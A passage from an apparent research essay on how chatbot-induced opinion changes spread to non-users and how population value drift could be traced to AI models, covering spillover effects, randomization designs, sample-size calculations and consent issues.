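The appeal raised turnout by about 10 percentage points among the people who heard it and by about 6 points among their housemates, a pass-through rate of about 60%. That rate includes households in which nobody mentioned the visit, so it must be higher in households where someone did.

There are good reasons not to expect the same 60% for opinions shaped by a chatbot. The figure is a ratio of two uncertain estimates, and it measures an action, not an opinion. The message to vote is short enough to repeat accurately, and a housemate may go to the polling station just because the other person is going. Two adults who live together also influence each other more than most people do, and more than the planner would influence the colleague.

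For *No Need to Watch* (2018), Druckman, Levendusky and McLain showed some participants a clip from a partisan television channel, then had them discuss its subject in small groups with people who had not seen it. When everyone in the group supported the same party, the non-viewers' opinions could move at least as far as those of people who had watched the clip without discussing it, a pass-through rate of 100% or more. The rate can exceed 100% because conversation adds something to the clip, such as the approval of people on one's own side. Influence worked differently in groups that mixed supporters of both parties, since the non-viewers could hear objections as well as the channel's case.

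The experiment shares a weakness with survey experiments on chatbots. The researchers made sure that viewers and non-viewers discussed the relevant subject soon after the clip, but outside the laboratory a viewer may not mention it for weeks, or ever. The result is best read as the rate at which opinions pass to non-viewers when such a conversation takes place. To estimate the rate outside the laboratory, it has to be multiplied by the chance that the conversation happens.

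Taylor Carlson studied what people leave out when they pass on the news. In the first of two experiments in *Through the Grapevine* (2019), participants read a news article and wrote a message telling someone else about it. The messages differed markedly from the articles. In the second experiment, Carlson gave a nationally representative sample either an article or one of these messages. Those who read a message learned significantly less than those who read an article.

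The exception was people who read a message from somebody knowledgeable who shared their politics. They learned as many facts as people who read the article, but came away with a different impression of what the facts meant. Similarly, a well-informed colleague could give the planner all of ChatGPT's evidence about road widening along with his own verdict on it. Her opinion would then partly reflect his, so a study that compared it with ChatGPT's answer could underestimate or overestimate the model's contribution.

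### Would a model's arguments travel better or worse?

Applying Nickerson's rate to the direct effects gives a rough estimate, probably too high, of the effect on a user's housemate. At 60%, the covert chatbot's 0.034 standard deviations would become 0.02, and the open conversation's 0.36 would become 0.22. An effect of 0.02 would be very hard to detect in any realistic study, while 0.22 would be easy to detect if people often had such conversations with a chatbot, but they seem not to. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of conversations with Claude in the United States were about elections and voting, and about 6% were about politics, public policy and social issues of any kind.

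The detail in a chatbot's argument may be the hardest part to pass on. Velez and colleagues suggest that open conversations persuade because they are sustained and full of information. A user who mentions the subject over lunch is more likely to offer a sentence or two, which is closer to the covert chatbot's passing remarks. Carlson's results also suggest that detail is lost in retelling. But a chatbot user can ask for the argument again in writing and forward it, which a television viewer usually can't do. The argument then loses no detail in retelling, and the contact reads model-written text, like the people Röttger and colleagues studied.

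A chatbot's argument could become more persuasive when a person repeats it. Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. The planner has no such reason to be suspicious of her colleague. The same is true of non-users who distrust chatbots but trust the friend who repeats the argument. The argument may lose this advantage if the friend says it came from a chatbot.

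A model's help could also make the friend more convincing. In another experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 802 readers divided 20 pence of real money between themselves and the writer of a paragraph. The researchers tripled the writer's share, and the writer could return some of it, so giving more was a sign of trust. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when a model had helped with the paragraph. However, they had never met the writer, and one well-written note will hardly change how someone sees a colleague of many years.

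Influence also depends on who people talk to. A partisan channel attracts viewers from one party, who often have friends in the same party, and Druckman and colleagues found the strongest influence in such groups. Chatbot use in the United States is almost equal among Republicans and Democrats, but users still talk mostly to their own friends, so an argument that suits one party could spread only among its supporters.

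A chatbot also differs from a television channel because it answers each user separately, while the channel shows every viewer the same programme. If ChatGPT gives everyone who asks the same argument about wider roads, the planner may hear it from three colleagues in one month. She will probably assume they reached it independently and find it more convincing than she should, which would raise the pass-through rate. If the chatbot instead gives each user arguments for what they already think, one colleague will bring her a better case for widening the road and another a better case against it. Both could influence her or other people in the office, but the office's average opinion would stay the same, so a study that measured only the average would find no influence.

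## Which experiments could detect second-hand influence?

An ordinary randomized trial gives a chatbot to some people and not to others, then compares the two groups. The comparison assumes that treating one person has no effect on anybody else. Suppose a trial gives half the staff of a planning office a chatbot that argues against widening roads. If the users repeat the argument at work, their colleagues in the control group change their minds too. The gap between the groups narrows, so the trial measures a smaller effect even though the chatbot has influenced more people.

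Recruiting strangers from different offices would keep the treatment from reaching the control group, but the experiment would then miss any effect on participants' colleagues. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, describes this gap in trials that ask people to quit social media. Participants stop for a few weeks while nearly all their friends continue, so the trial estimates what one person gains by quitting alone. Felton compares this to persuading one person to quit smoking in a cramped building full of heavy smokers. The public argument is about mass adoption, which could also harm teenagers who have never had an account.

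Some of the ways social media might reach a teenager who doesn't use it have close parallels for models. Her friends can show her posts, just as a colleague can forward a chatbot's answer. They can pass on anxiety they developed online, much as the transport planner's colleague passed on an argument. Institutions also adapt, as when newspapers choose stories that will be widely shared or an employer starts writing its reports with a model. Felton suggests trials that randomize whole groups could be valuable for studying widespread access to generative AI.

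Some researchers check for a contaminated control group by removing anyone with links to a user. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025), an observational comparison of researchers, dropped every comparison author with a connection to an AI-assisted writer. The estimated productivity gains were then 25% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 88% in 2025, so contamination did not create the result. But the check discards the people who might show second-hand influence, and it does not show how large that influence could be.

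### Direct, spillover and total effects

To separate the effects, researchers define a person's potential outcomes, which are the results that person would have under different conditions. Let *Y*(*z*, *s*) be a planner's agreement, from 0 to 100, that wider roads soon fill up. Here *z* is 1 if she uses the chatbot and 0 if she does not, and *s* is the share of her colleagues who use it. A study compares averages over many people. These are made-up figures for two kinds of office:

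| Who | Notation | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of an office with no users | *Y*(0, 0) | 50 |
| Non-users in an office where half the staff use it | *Y*(0, ½) | 53 |
| Users in an office where half the staff use it | *Y*(1, ½) | 60 |

Three differences matter:

- The direct effect compares users with non-users in the same office: 60 − 53 = 7.
- The spillover effect compares non-users who have users around them with people who have none: 53 − 50 = 3.
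- The total effect compares users with people in an office that has no users: 60 − 50 = 10.

An ordinary trial inside one office would measure the 7 but miss the 3. The terms are common in vaccine research, where *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* explains them using two populations, one partly vaccinated and one unvaccinated. The spillover effect (or "indirect effect") is the benefit an unvaccinated person can get from other people's vaccinations.

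The names for these effects vary between fields, and the differences affect the pass-through rate. That rate is the spillover effect divided by the total effect, here 3/10, or 30%. Dividing by the direct effect would give 3/7, or 43%, because the direct effect excludes the part that reached both groups. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016), which deals with households, avoids the problem by reporting the spillover effect alongside a "primary effect", defined as the effect on a treated person compared with someone in an untreated household. The total effect of 10 also includes the influence that users in the same office have on one another.

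### Two-stage randomization

Measuring all three effects takes two rounds of random assignment:

1. Find groups whose members talk to one another but rarely to members of other groups, such as offices in different cities.
2. Randomly assign each group a treated share, for example none, a quarter or half.
3. Within each group, randomly choose which members get the chatbot until the group reaches its share.
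4. Measure everyone's opinions before and after, including those of people who got nothing.
5. Compare untreated members of the treated groups with members of the untreated groups. The difference is the spillover effect.

Assigning the groups at random makes the offices comparable. Choosing people at random within each office keeps the non-users from being just the staff who distrust chatbots.

Using several treated shares also shows whether influence grows as more colleagues use the chatbot. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) provides tests of whether each untreated person's outcome stays the same or rises as the treated share goes up, whether spillover is zero for everyone, and whether everyone's spillover is below a limit fixed in advance. The last test would be useful for studying models' influence, which can be real but too small to matter.

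A health programme in Honduras used the full design. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes how researchers randomly assigned villages to different dosages and then randomly chose households within them, assuming that people could influence others in their own village but not in other villages. Such trials are rare, as *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes for vaccine studies. One obvious reason is the expense, since researchers need many separate groups. The design can also be less precise than a simpler trial if there turns out to be no spillover. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) analyses this loss of precision.

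The hospital trial in Sichuan is the closest example with a chatbot. Each doctor's patients formed a group, in which either none or half were offered the chatbot. The trial shows how quickly an effect is diluted. Chen and colleagues note that comparing all patients in the two kinds of group shows only about half the effect of offering the chatbot and a tenth of the effect of using it, because half the patients in the treated groups had no access and most of the others ignored it.

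The hospital also assigned chatbot access separately for each appointment. A patient could therefore use the chatbot before one visit and count as untreated at the next, when the link had expired but the patient still knew whatever they had learned. A study of second-hand influence should assign people once and keep them in the same condition throughout.

The hardest step in applying this design to models is finding separate groups of people. Offices in different cities may have no staff in common, but their planners read the same websites and professional journals. Any influence that reaches treated and untreated offices equally cancels out when researchers compare their results. Two-stage randomization can therefore measure what spreads through conversation and internal documents, but it will miss the effect of model-written text on the open web. To measure that effect, an experiment would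 have to change what large parts of a country read.

### Mapping who talks to whom

Many people belong to more than one group. The planner has colleagues, but she also has friends, relatives and neighbours, each with contacts of their own. In such cases researchers need a map of who talks to whom and a rule, called an exposure mapping, for calculating each person's exposure from that map.

*Optimal Treatment Assignment Rules on Networked Populations* (Ananth, 2026) gives an example of a rule that uses three facts about a person: whether they are treated, how many of their contacts are treated, and how many contacts they have. If the treatment is chatbot use, the rule counts how many of a person's contacts use the chatbot but doesn't consider which ones.

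The number of contacts a person has matters because sociable people are more likely to know a user. If researchers treat a quarter of a population at random, someone with one contact has a 25% chance of knowing a treated person, while someone with ten contacts has a 94% chance. Comparing everyone who knows a user with everyone who doesn't would partly compare sociable people with solitary ones. Researchers should compare people with the same number of contacts, or weight the results to adjust for that number.

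The rule must also specify how far influence travels. *Experimenting with Networks* (Chandrasekhar and Jackson, 2025) describes a model in which influence shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. If the factor were 0.3, a friend of a user would receive 30% of the effect, and a friend of that friend 9%. Effects that reach the same person by several paths would add up. When influence fades this fast, people a few steps away can serve as a comparison group. But if a view told to anyone soon reaches everyone, nobody remains unexposed, and the experiment fails even with a perfect map.

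Real maps of people's contacts are incomplete because surveys usually ask for only a few names, and people forget or leave out the rest. Suppose everyone has four contacts but names only two, and researchers randomly assign a quarter of the population to use a model. Knowing at least one user moves a person's opinion by 3 points. Someone who named no users still has a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) of knowing one among the two contacts they left out. The supposedly unexposed group moves by an average of 1.3 points (0.44 × 3), so the study reports a spillover effect of 1.7 points instead of 3.

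Links on the map that carry no influence cause the same kind of underestimate. If the planner names a colleague she never discusses roads with, she counts as exposed even though nothing has reached her.

The assumed rule for how influence spreads may also be wrong, even when the map of contacts is right. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (Xu and Forastiere, 2026) shows how much bias follows when researchers assume that only direct contacts matter or misjudge how several contacts combine. Xu and Forastiere instead assume only that influence stays within a wide boundary, such as a whole village, and make no assumption about how it works inside. They then estimate how a person's outcome would change if people at a given distance had a higher chance of treatment. They applied this method to the Honduran trial, for which researchers had recorded the villagers' social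 networks before it began.

Some social media accounts may not belong to people. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method for estimating effects on humans without knowing which accounts are human or who interacts with whom. The method gives each account a probability of being human, forms subgroups with different average probabilities and different shares of treated accounts, and fits a model to how the subgroups' average outcomes change over time. It worked in a simulation, but language models played both the humans and the bots. It estimates what would happen to humans if every account were treated, so the result combines direct and second-hand influence.

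### Treating one member of a household

Two adults who live together form a very small group, so researchers hardly need a map. Applied to a persuasive chatbot, the household design is still a proposal:

1. Recruit couples or housemates, and survey both people separately.
2. Choose one person in each household at random to talk to a chatbot.
3. In half the households, again chosen at random, have the chatbot argue for a position on some policy. In the others, have it discuss an unrelated subject.
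4. Survey both people again, and compare the partners who never used the chatbot.

The unrelated conversations are necessary because taking part in a study may start a discussion at home. They serve the same purpose as the recycling message in Nickerson's canvassing experiment. The researchers also need to ask the partners whether they read any of the chat, because those who did received the model's argument directly.

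An earlier study, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), treated one member of a pair, though its pairs were strangers. It matched 1,574 people online with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In randomly chosen conversations, one of the two received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3 for rewording messages more politely or showing more understanding. People accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. In surveys of both sides afterwards, partners without the assistant were more willing to respect their political opponents' views than people in conversations where neither side had it.

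Neither side's policy views changed, as Argyle and colleagues intended, because the assistant altered the tone of the messages but not their position. The experiment shows that a model can affect someone who has no access to it, in this case through text. It doesn't show whether an opinion would pass from one person to the other. It also doesn't show whether the effect lasts, because the partners answered the survey straight after the chat.

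Household experiments would also probably overestimate second-hand influence between people who are less close, such as the planner and her colleague, however the experiments are designed.

### Offering access

Researchers can't force people to use a chatbot and can rarely stop them from using one. They can offer free access to randomly chosen groups, then account for the people who ignore the offer and those who use a chatbot without it. Chen and colleagues did this with patients, but using the method to measure how opinions spread to colleagues is still only a proposal.

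The adjustment divides the difference in non-users' opinions by the difference in chatbot use. Suppose 60% of staff use a chatbot in offices that receive the offer, and 40% use one in offices that don't. The offer has raised use by 20 percentage points. If non-users' opinions differ by 0.6 points between the two kinds of office, the estimated effect of going from no users to all users is 0.6/0.20, or 3 points. This assumes that the offer affects non-users only by changing how many colleagues use a chatbot, that it makes nobody less likely to use one, and that influence rises in proportion to the number of users.

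If offering people a chatbot changes use by 20 percentage points instead of 100, the effect the study can observe is a fifth as large, so it needs a sample 25 times as large. The patients in Sichuan were mostly from rural areas and had little experience of AI, so few would have had a chatbot otherwise. An offer changes use less in a country where half of adults already use a chatbot.

Researchers could instead pay people to stop using models, but Felton gives two reasons for caution. Quitting may not undo the effects of years of use, so it can have a smaller effect than starting. Many people also fail to comply. In a trial that asked groups of friends or acquaintances to deactivate social media together, only about a third of the other group members did so. Felton adds that when compliance is incomplete in a trial of whole groups, researchers can calculate only a range for the effect on those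 who comply.

Non-users may also start using the chatbot during the study. Once half the office has free access, the planner may try it herself, and any change in her opinion could then be first-hand. Excluding her from the analysis could bias the result, because people who still abstain at the end may be the hardest to influence. Researchers should record everyone's use, analyze people in the groups they were originally assigned to, and report how much of the effect could have come from new users.

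### A tracer

Researchers could use word choice as a tracer. When two wordings mean the same thing, the model would pick one at random for each user and keep using it with that user. Researchers would then look for that wording in the speech of people who know the user but have not used the model. The picture-guessing game with "mug" and "cup" looked for the word in the players' own speech, but nobody seems to have checked whether it spread to their friends.

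The same method could work for arguments. When asked about road widening, the chatbot would give some users a true example from one city and the rest an equally good true example from another. Suppose a planner later mentions the city her colleague was shown. If this happens across many such pairs more often than chance would explain, the examples must have spread from users to their contacts.

A tracer has a practical advantage over the other designs because every participant gets a working chatbot. Any fashion for one wording affects the groups assigned to each version equally. If the model chooses a version separately for each user, a contact who secretly uses the same chatbot need not spoil the result. The contact's version would match the colleague's only half the time, which adds noise but does not look like second-hand influence. If the model chose one version for the whole office,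 first-hand and second-hand influence would be indistinguishable.

The two versions must be equally accurate and persuasive, and the researchers should test this beforehand. The versions also need to be ordinary enough that users don't notice them, but not so common that contacts would often use them anyway. A tracer only shows that content has spread. The planner might repeat the example in order to disagree with it, so the researchers would still have to ask her what she thinks.

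### How many people would it take?

Suppose a study compares the opinions of untreated people whose contact had a persuasive chatbot with those of untreated people whose contact had an ordinary one. The number needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (*r* × *d*)²

where *d* is the effect on users in standard deviations and *r* is the pass-through rate. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size.

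A rate of 0.3 is a reasonable starting point. *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels within Households and Families* (Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues, 2017) reports that when young Danes received text messages urging them to vote, about 30% of the effect passed to others in the household, including parents. A housemate can overhear a canvasser at the door but is unlikely to see a text message, so text messages are closer to a private chat than the canvassing behind Nickerson's 60% figure. However, the 30% figure is for voting, not opinions.

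With *r* = 0.3, an open conversation that moves its user by 0.36 standard deviations would move a contact by 0.108. Detecting that takes 15.7/0.108², or about 1,350 contacts per arm. The covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 becomes 0.0102, which takes about 151,000. The table shows how much depends on the assumed rate:

| Pass-through rate | Contacts per arm, open conversation (0.36) | Contacts per arm, covert argument (0.034) |
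|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,100 | 1,360,000 |
| 0.3 | 1,350 | 151,000 |
| 0.6 | 340 | 37,700 |

Halving the effect quadruples the sample, so the tenfold difference between the two kinds of persuasion becomes a difference of more than a hundredfold.

These numbers apply when each contact comes from a separate household. People in the same office resemble one another, so each additional colleague adds less information. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of contacts measured per group and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers. With ten contacts per office and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the study would need about 1,950 contacts per arm for the open conversation and 219,000 for the covert one.

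Repeated surveys can greatly reduce the number of contacts needed. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's views, and their estimate of the covert effect had a standard error of 0.018. The formula above gives about 0.040 for groups of that size. If contacts' answers were as predictable, about a fifth of the sample would be enough, or roughly 280 contacts per arm for the open conversation and 31,000 for the covert one. But six surveys about basic income might prompt a household to discuss it.

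Academic researchers probably could not recruit even 31,000 contacts per arm. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters to get 3,160 participants. At that rate, finding 62,000 contacts would take nearly 100 million invitations, and the uncorrected figure of 302,000 would take more invitations than there are people in the United States. Choosing users whose conversations offer more openings for the argument might not help. Velez and colleagues predicted these openings from participants' earlier chats. The third of participants with the most predicted openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

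A tracer could need fewer people because its effect on users can be larger. Players in the picture game were 35 percentage points more likely to use a word if the chatbot had used it than if the chatbot had used its synonym. If 30% of that effect passed to a contact, about 340 contacts per arm would be enough to detect it. But the game tested players within minutes. If only a tenth of the effect remained when the user next spoke to the contact, the study would need about 34,000 contacts per arm. Testing many pairs of words on each person would reduce that number.

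The most practical first experiment is to have one member of each household hold an open conversation with a model. This would measure how readily people pass on an opinion after a strong attempt to persuade them, not how much they pass on in daily life.

### Consent and deception

Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but not which subject the chatbot would argue about. Review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review. That arrangement covers only the chatbot's users. In a study of second-hand influence, researchers also try to change the opinions of people who never signed up to use a chatbot, and telling those people about the attempt would alter how they listen.

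In the household design, both people can consent to a study of technology and public opinion that may expose either of them to persuasion, directly or through the other. Both should learn the full purpose at the end. Voluntary consent is harder to get in an office, because employees may feel unable to refuse a study their employer supports. The Sichuan trial had approval from a university review board, but the doctors, who were among its subjects, didn't know that an experiment was under way.

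The users' chats raise a separate problem, since people tell chatbots about their partners and colleagues. Velez and colleagues had a system that alerted them to sensitive conversations, so a research team may read about someone who has not agreed to take part in the study.

Some deception is hard to avoid, but researchers can limit it by having the chatbot argue openly, use only accurate claims, and discuss a subject on which reasonable people disagree. A tracer involves the least deception, because both versions are true and neither is meant to change anyone's view. Companies already test different versions of their products on users and could run such a study at a larger scale than any university. Their users' friends would still not know about the study, which is a good reason for outside review.

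### How long to follow people

An effect on a contact appears later than the effect on the user, because the two have to talk first. A survey on the day of the chat would miss it, and six months later it might have faded. If the open conversation's effect on the user fell to about 60% of its initial size after three weeks, as in Velez and colleagues' side experiment on social media, and the user raised the subject only then, the contact would move by about 0.065 standard deviations instead of 0.108. The study would then need some 3,700 contacts per arm instead of 1,350.

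Some effects persist. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in people's moral judgements lasted for two weeks after the chat and grew over that time. In Sichuan, the drop in prescribing had disappeared three to six months after the trial, but patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to get a diagnostic test, though this difference was only marginally significant. Both results concern people with direct access to a chatbot.

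Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after their last one, but cancelled it because the effect was so small. A study of contacts should commit to its later surveys in advance, since influence that passes slowly might only show up then. Surveys after one week, one month and six months would detect both a delayed rise and a later decline. The researchers would have to wait until the last survey to tell participants the full purpose, because a user who learns that the chatbot was arguing on purpose will probably mention it at home.

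Control groups are hard to maintain in studies that last years because staff change jobs, couples separate, and people in the untreated groups start using chatbots. A lasting change in values across a population would take longer than most experiments can keep their groups separate, so studying it also requires observing whole populations over time.

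## How could a drift in a population's values be traced to models?

Value drift is a lasting change in what a population considers good, important or acceptable. Suppose that over ten years more people in the transport planner's country come to value pedestrians' safety over drivers' time. Chatbots may have contributed, but so may a series of fatal accidents, a campaign by cyclists or a generation that drives less.

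A change in values is much harder to trace to models than the spread of a word like "delve", which can be identified by its spelling and whose use rose and fell within about three years. A value has no fixed wording, and people may show it only in how they vote. Values also tend to change slowly, partly because younger people replace older ones. An effect of the models could take a decade to show up in surveys, and by then there may be hardly any non-users left to study.

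### A test with many questions

Researchers could treat survey questions in the way Yakura and colleagues treated words, when they tested whether those ChatGPT favours most had risen most on podcasts. Nobody seems to have published such a test for values, so what follows is a proposal:

1. Collect questions that surveys asked in the same words before ChatGPT's release and again some years later.
2. Put each question to the main models many times and record their usual answer.
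3. Subtract the public's earlier answer from the models' answer. This is the gap.
4. Test whether opinion moved further towards the models on questions where the gap was larger.

For question *i*, the regression is

change*ᵢ* = *α* + *β* × gap*ᵢ* + *γ* × trend*ᵢ* + error*ᵢ*

where the change is the movement in public opinion after ChatGPT's release and the trend is the movement over an equally long period before it. The table gives invented figures for the percentage who agree with five statements:

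| Statement | Public, 2021 | Models | Gap | Public, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians' safety should come before drivers' time | 40 | 90 | +50 | 44 | +4 |
| Drivers should pay to enter city centres | 35 | 65 | +30 | 38 | +3 |
| Schools should teach cycling | 60 | 70 | +10 | 61 | +1 |
| Cameras should enforce every speed limit | 55 | 45 | −10 | 56 | +1 |
| Every new home should have a parking space | 70 | 40 | −30 | 69 | −1 |

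If we leave out the earlier trend, the line that best fits these figures is change = 1 + 0.06 × gap. Agreement rose by one point regardless of the gap, and the public also closed 6% of its gap with the models.

The public's earlier answer is part of both the gap and the change, so an error in it produces a false link between them. If the 2021 survey by chance understated support for a statement by 3 points, the gap and the change would both be 3 points too high. With 1,000 people per survey and gaps as varied as these, the error adds only about 0.003 to *β*. Researchers can avoid the false link by calculating the gap from half of the earlier respondents and the change from the other half.

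The World Values Survey already asks questions suitable for measuring a drift in values. It has run seven waves since 1981, and the latest covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 people in each. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that when the survey repeats a question, it reuses the earlier translation.

### Which values do models express?

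*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work to the second step. The researchers told models to pretend to be US voters and give one-word answers to 46 policy questions from an election survey of 60,000 people. On a scale built from all the answers, every model fell on the Democratic side. When the researchers scored each model on each issue separately, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

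Much of this tilt seems to come from the later stages of training. In three model families, Aldahoul and colleagues compared the version trained only to predict text with the version also trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version was always further left, by 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about seven points apart.

However, few users ask a chatbot to pretend to be a voter and answer in one word. The same researchers also put political questions from real ChatGPT conversations to five newer models and had a panel of three other models classify the answers. The panel classed 81% of ChatGPT's original answers as neutral, compared with between 64% and 80% of the newer models' answers. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, but a test that forces one-word answers would greatly exaggerate the political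 lean users encounter. The gap should therefore be measured using ordinary conversations.

Even in ordinary conversations, a model may have no single usual answer. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed a randomly chosen political identity before asking about a topic. On abortion, GPT took a position that matched each user's own, Google's Gemma always refused to take one, and Claude took one with strongly conservative users 35% of the time but almost never with anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position regardless of the user's political identity.

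A chatbot that mirrors its users' views doesn't shift their values in a common direction, so the many-question test would miss its influence. The test is suited to subjects on which models give everyone much the same answer.

Models' value rankings can also differ between abstract questions and concrete dilemmas. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a standard questionnaire on ten basic values and then 1,440 dilemmas in which two of the values conflicted. Tradition and benevolence (care for people close to you) ranked higher in the dilemmas than on the questionnaire for all ten models. Conformity ranked lower for nine of them, and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) for eight. Public surveys use abstract questions, but users mostly bring chatbots concrete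 problems, so the values users encounter may differ from those a questionnaire measures.

### How stable are the answers?

Rewording a question changes some answers but not the overall pattern. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their instruction or dropped the pretence of being a voter, the new answers agreed with the originals at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7. For a model that supports half the proposals and opposes the rest, that would mean about 15% of its answers changed. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording moderately affected the values models reported but hardly affected their choices when they had to act on a value.

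Assigning the model a role matters much more. Zhang and colleagues had models argue for one side of a dilemma, then the other. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support for the value was highest when the role favoured it, lowest when the role opposed it, and in between when the model had no role.

Evidence is mixed on whether models give the same answers when a prompt is repeated. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept changing their answers to a subjective task, predicting the emoji in a tweet, even with settings meant to reduce randomness. But that task reveals little about values. On the policy questions, Aldahoul and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between runs, with a median kappa above 0.95.

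Models' answers also depend on the country and the language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared three leading models' advice on ten personal dilemmas with World Values Survey answers from ten countries. On average, the models were more individualist than the public by 0.76 on the study's scale. The difference was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan, where the models' advice matched a traditional stereotype of the country instead of its people's current views. Writing in the local language made Claude more collectivist and Gemini more individualist, and left GPT-5.4 unchanged.

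These differences could strengthen the test. If models are changing values, Nigerians should become more individualist on questions where the models give individualist answers, while the Japanese should move slightly the other way. A worldwide trend towards individualism would not produce that pattern. But countries also differ in how many people use models, so researchers would have to allow for that.

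Successive versions of models have moved in different political directions. *POW* (2025) found that most developers' later models leaned further left and were more socially liberal than their earlier ones. But in the real conversations, GPT-4's answers were more evenly balanced than GPT-3.5's. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

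Researchers need a dated record of models' answers. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that nobody can recover what a chatbot would have answered last year to a question nobody asked it then. Their project repeats questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. The rise disappeared a week later, so a yearly audit would probably have missed it.

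### What else could produce the same slope?

A positive *β* shows only that opinion moved towards the models' answers, which could happen without any influence from them. Models learn from human-written text, and their positions may resemble those of younger or more educated people. If the rest of the population was already moving that way, *β* would be positive even without chatbots.

Researchers can check this by running the same regression, with the same model answers, on two surveys from before ChatGPT, such as 2016 and 2021. If *β* is 0.05 for those years and 0.06 afterwards, only the 0.01 increase could be due to the models. This check also accounts for the tendency of very unpopular opinions to become less unpopular over time, which looks like movement towards the models' answers when those answers favour such opinions.

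A general swing in politics is harder to separate from the models' influence because opinions on different questions move together. The 46 election-survey questions cover only eight issue areas, and a single left–right dimension accounts for 32% of the variation in people's answers. An unpopular conservative president could push opinion leftwards on dozens of the questions at once, and this would look like the models' influence because the models lean left on most of the same questions. A standard regression would also make the result seem far more certain than it is, because it would treat the questions as independent.

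One remedy is to add a term indicating whether agreeing with a statement is the liberal or the conservative answer. The slope then depends on whether opinion moved furthest on the questions with the largest gaps, not simply on whether it moved left. Including questions with no political side, such as how much independence to give a teenager, would also help.

Researchers can also compare these results with opinion on questions where models decline to take a side. If models are causing the drift, opinion on these questions should move no more than it did before ChatGPT, unless balanced answers themselves move people towards the middle. If it moves as much as opinion on the other questions, something other than the models is probably responsible.

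Models also differ in their political answers. Aldahoul and colleagues closely compared eight models on the election survey and found that Claude gave the most conservative answers on abortion and Gemini gave the most conservative answers on climate. If models cause the drift, the views of people around Claude users should shift differently from the views of people around Gemini users. But people may choose a chatbot that suits their politics, so the best evidence would come from workplaces where the employer chose the chatbot.

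This comparison may have little to detect. *DeliberationBench* (2026) analysed 4,088 conversations between people and several models on 12 topics and found no reliable difference in how the models affected people's views. Comparing versions of a model might work better, because a new release changes the answers millions of people receive on a known date. Han similarly predicts that people's language should change some time after the model's does, and most strongly where exposure is greatest. If people's language consistently changed first, that would count against the theory.

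The effect on users may be very small to begin with. Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,523 people discuss policy proposals with models for three minutes each. Models told to argue for a side moved people's answers 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than the same models did without that instruction. Models that only discussed the subject had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided beforehand would matter. A study of three-minute conversations can't rule out a slow change over years of use, but this one gives no reason to expect a large change.

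### Looking only at non-users

Even a convincing slope for the whole population would mix first-hand and second-hand influence. Separating the two requires a panel, a group of people surveyed repeatedly. In *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative panel of 12,224 US residents about their model use twice, a year apart. To trace values, a panel study would also have to record people's opinions, whether they read AI summaries in search results, and which of the people they talk to use a model.

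The analysis would keep only people who were non-users in every survey. For question *i* and person *j*, the regression becomes

change*ᵢⱼ* = *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *θ* × gap*ᵢ* × *sⱼ* + error*ᵢⱼ*

where *sⱼ* is the share of the person's contacts who use a model. The term *aᵢ* removes whatever moved all non-users equally on a question, and *bⱼ* removes a person's tendency to agree more with everything. What remains is whether non-users surrounded by users moved further towards the models than non-users who know none.

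If *θ* is 0.02, then on the statement about pedestrians, where the gap is 50 points, non-users whose contacts all use a model would move one point further than non-users with no contacts who use one. With 2,500 people in each group and a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two answers, the margin of error on that difference is nearly three points. The study could detect the effect only by combining many questions, and it would need even more if the answers all follow the same political swings.

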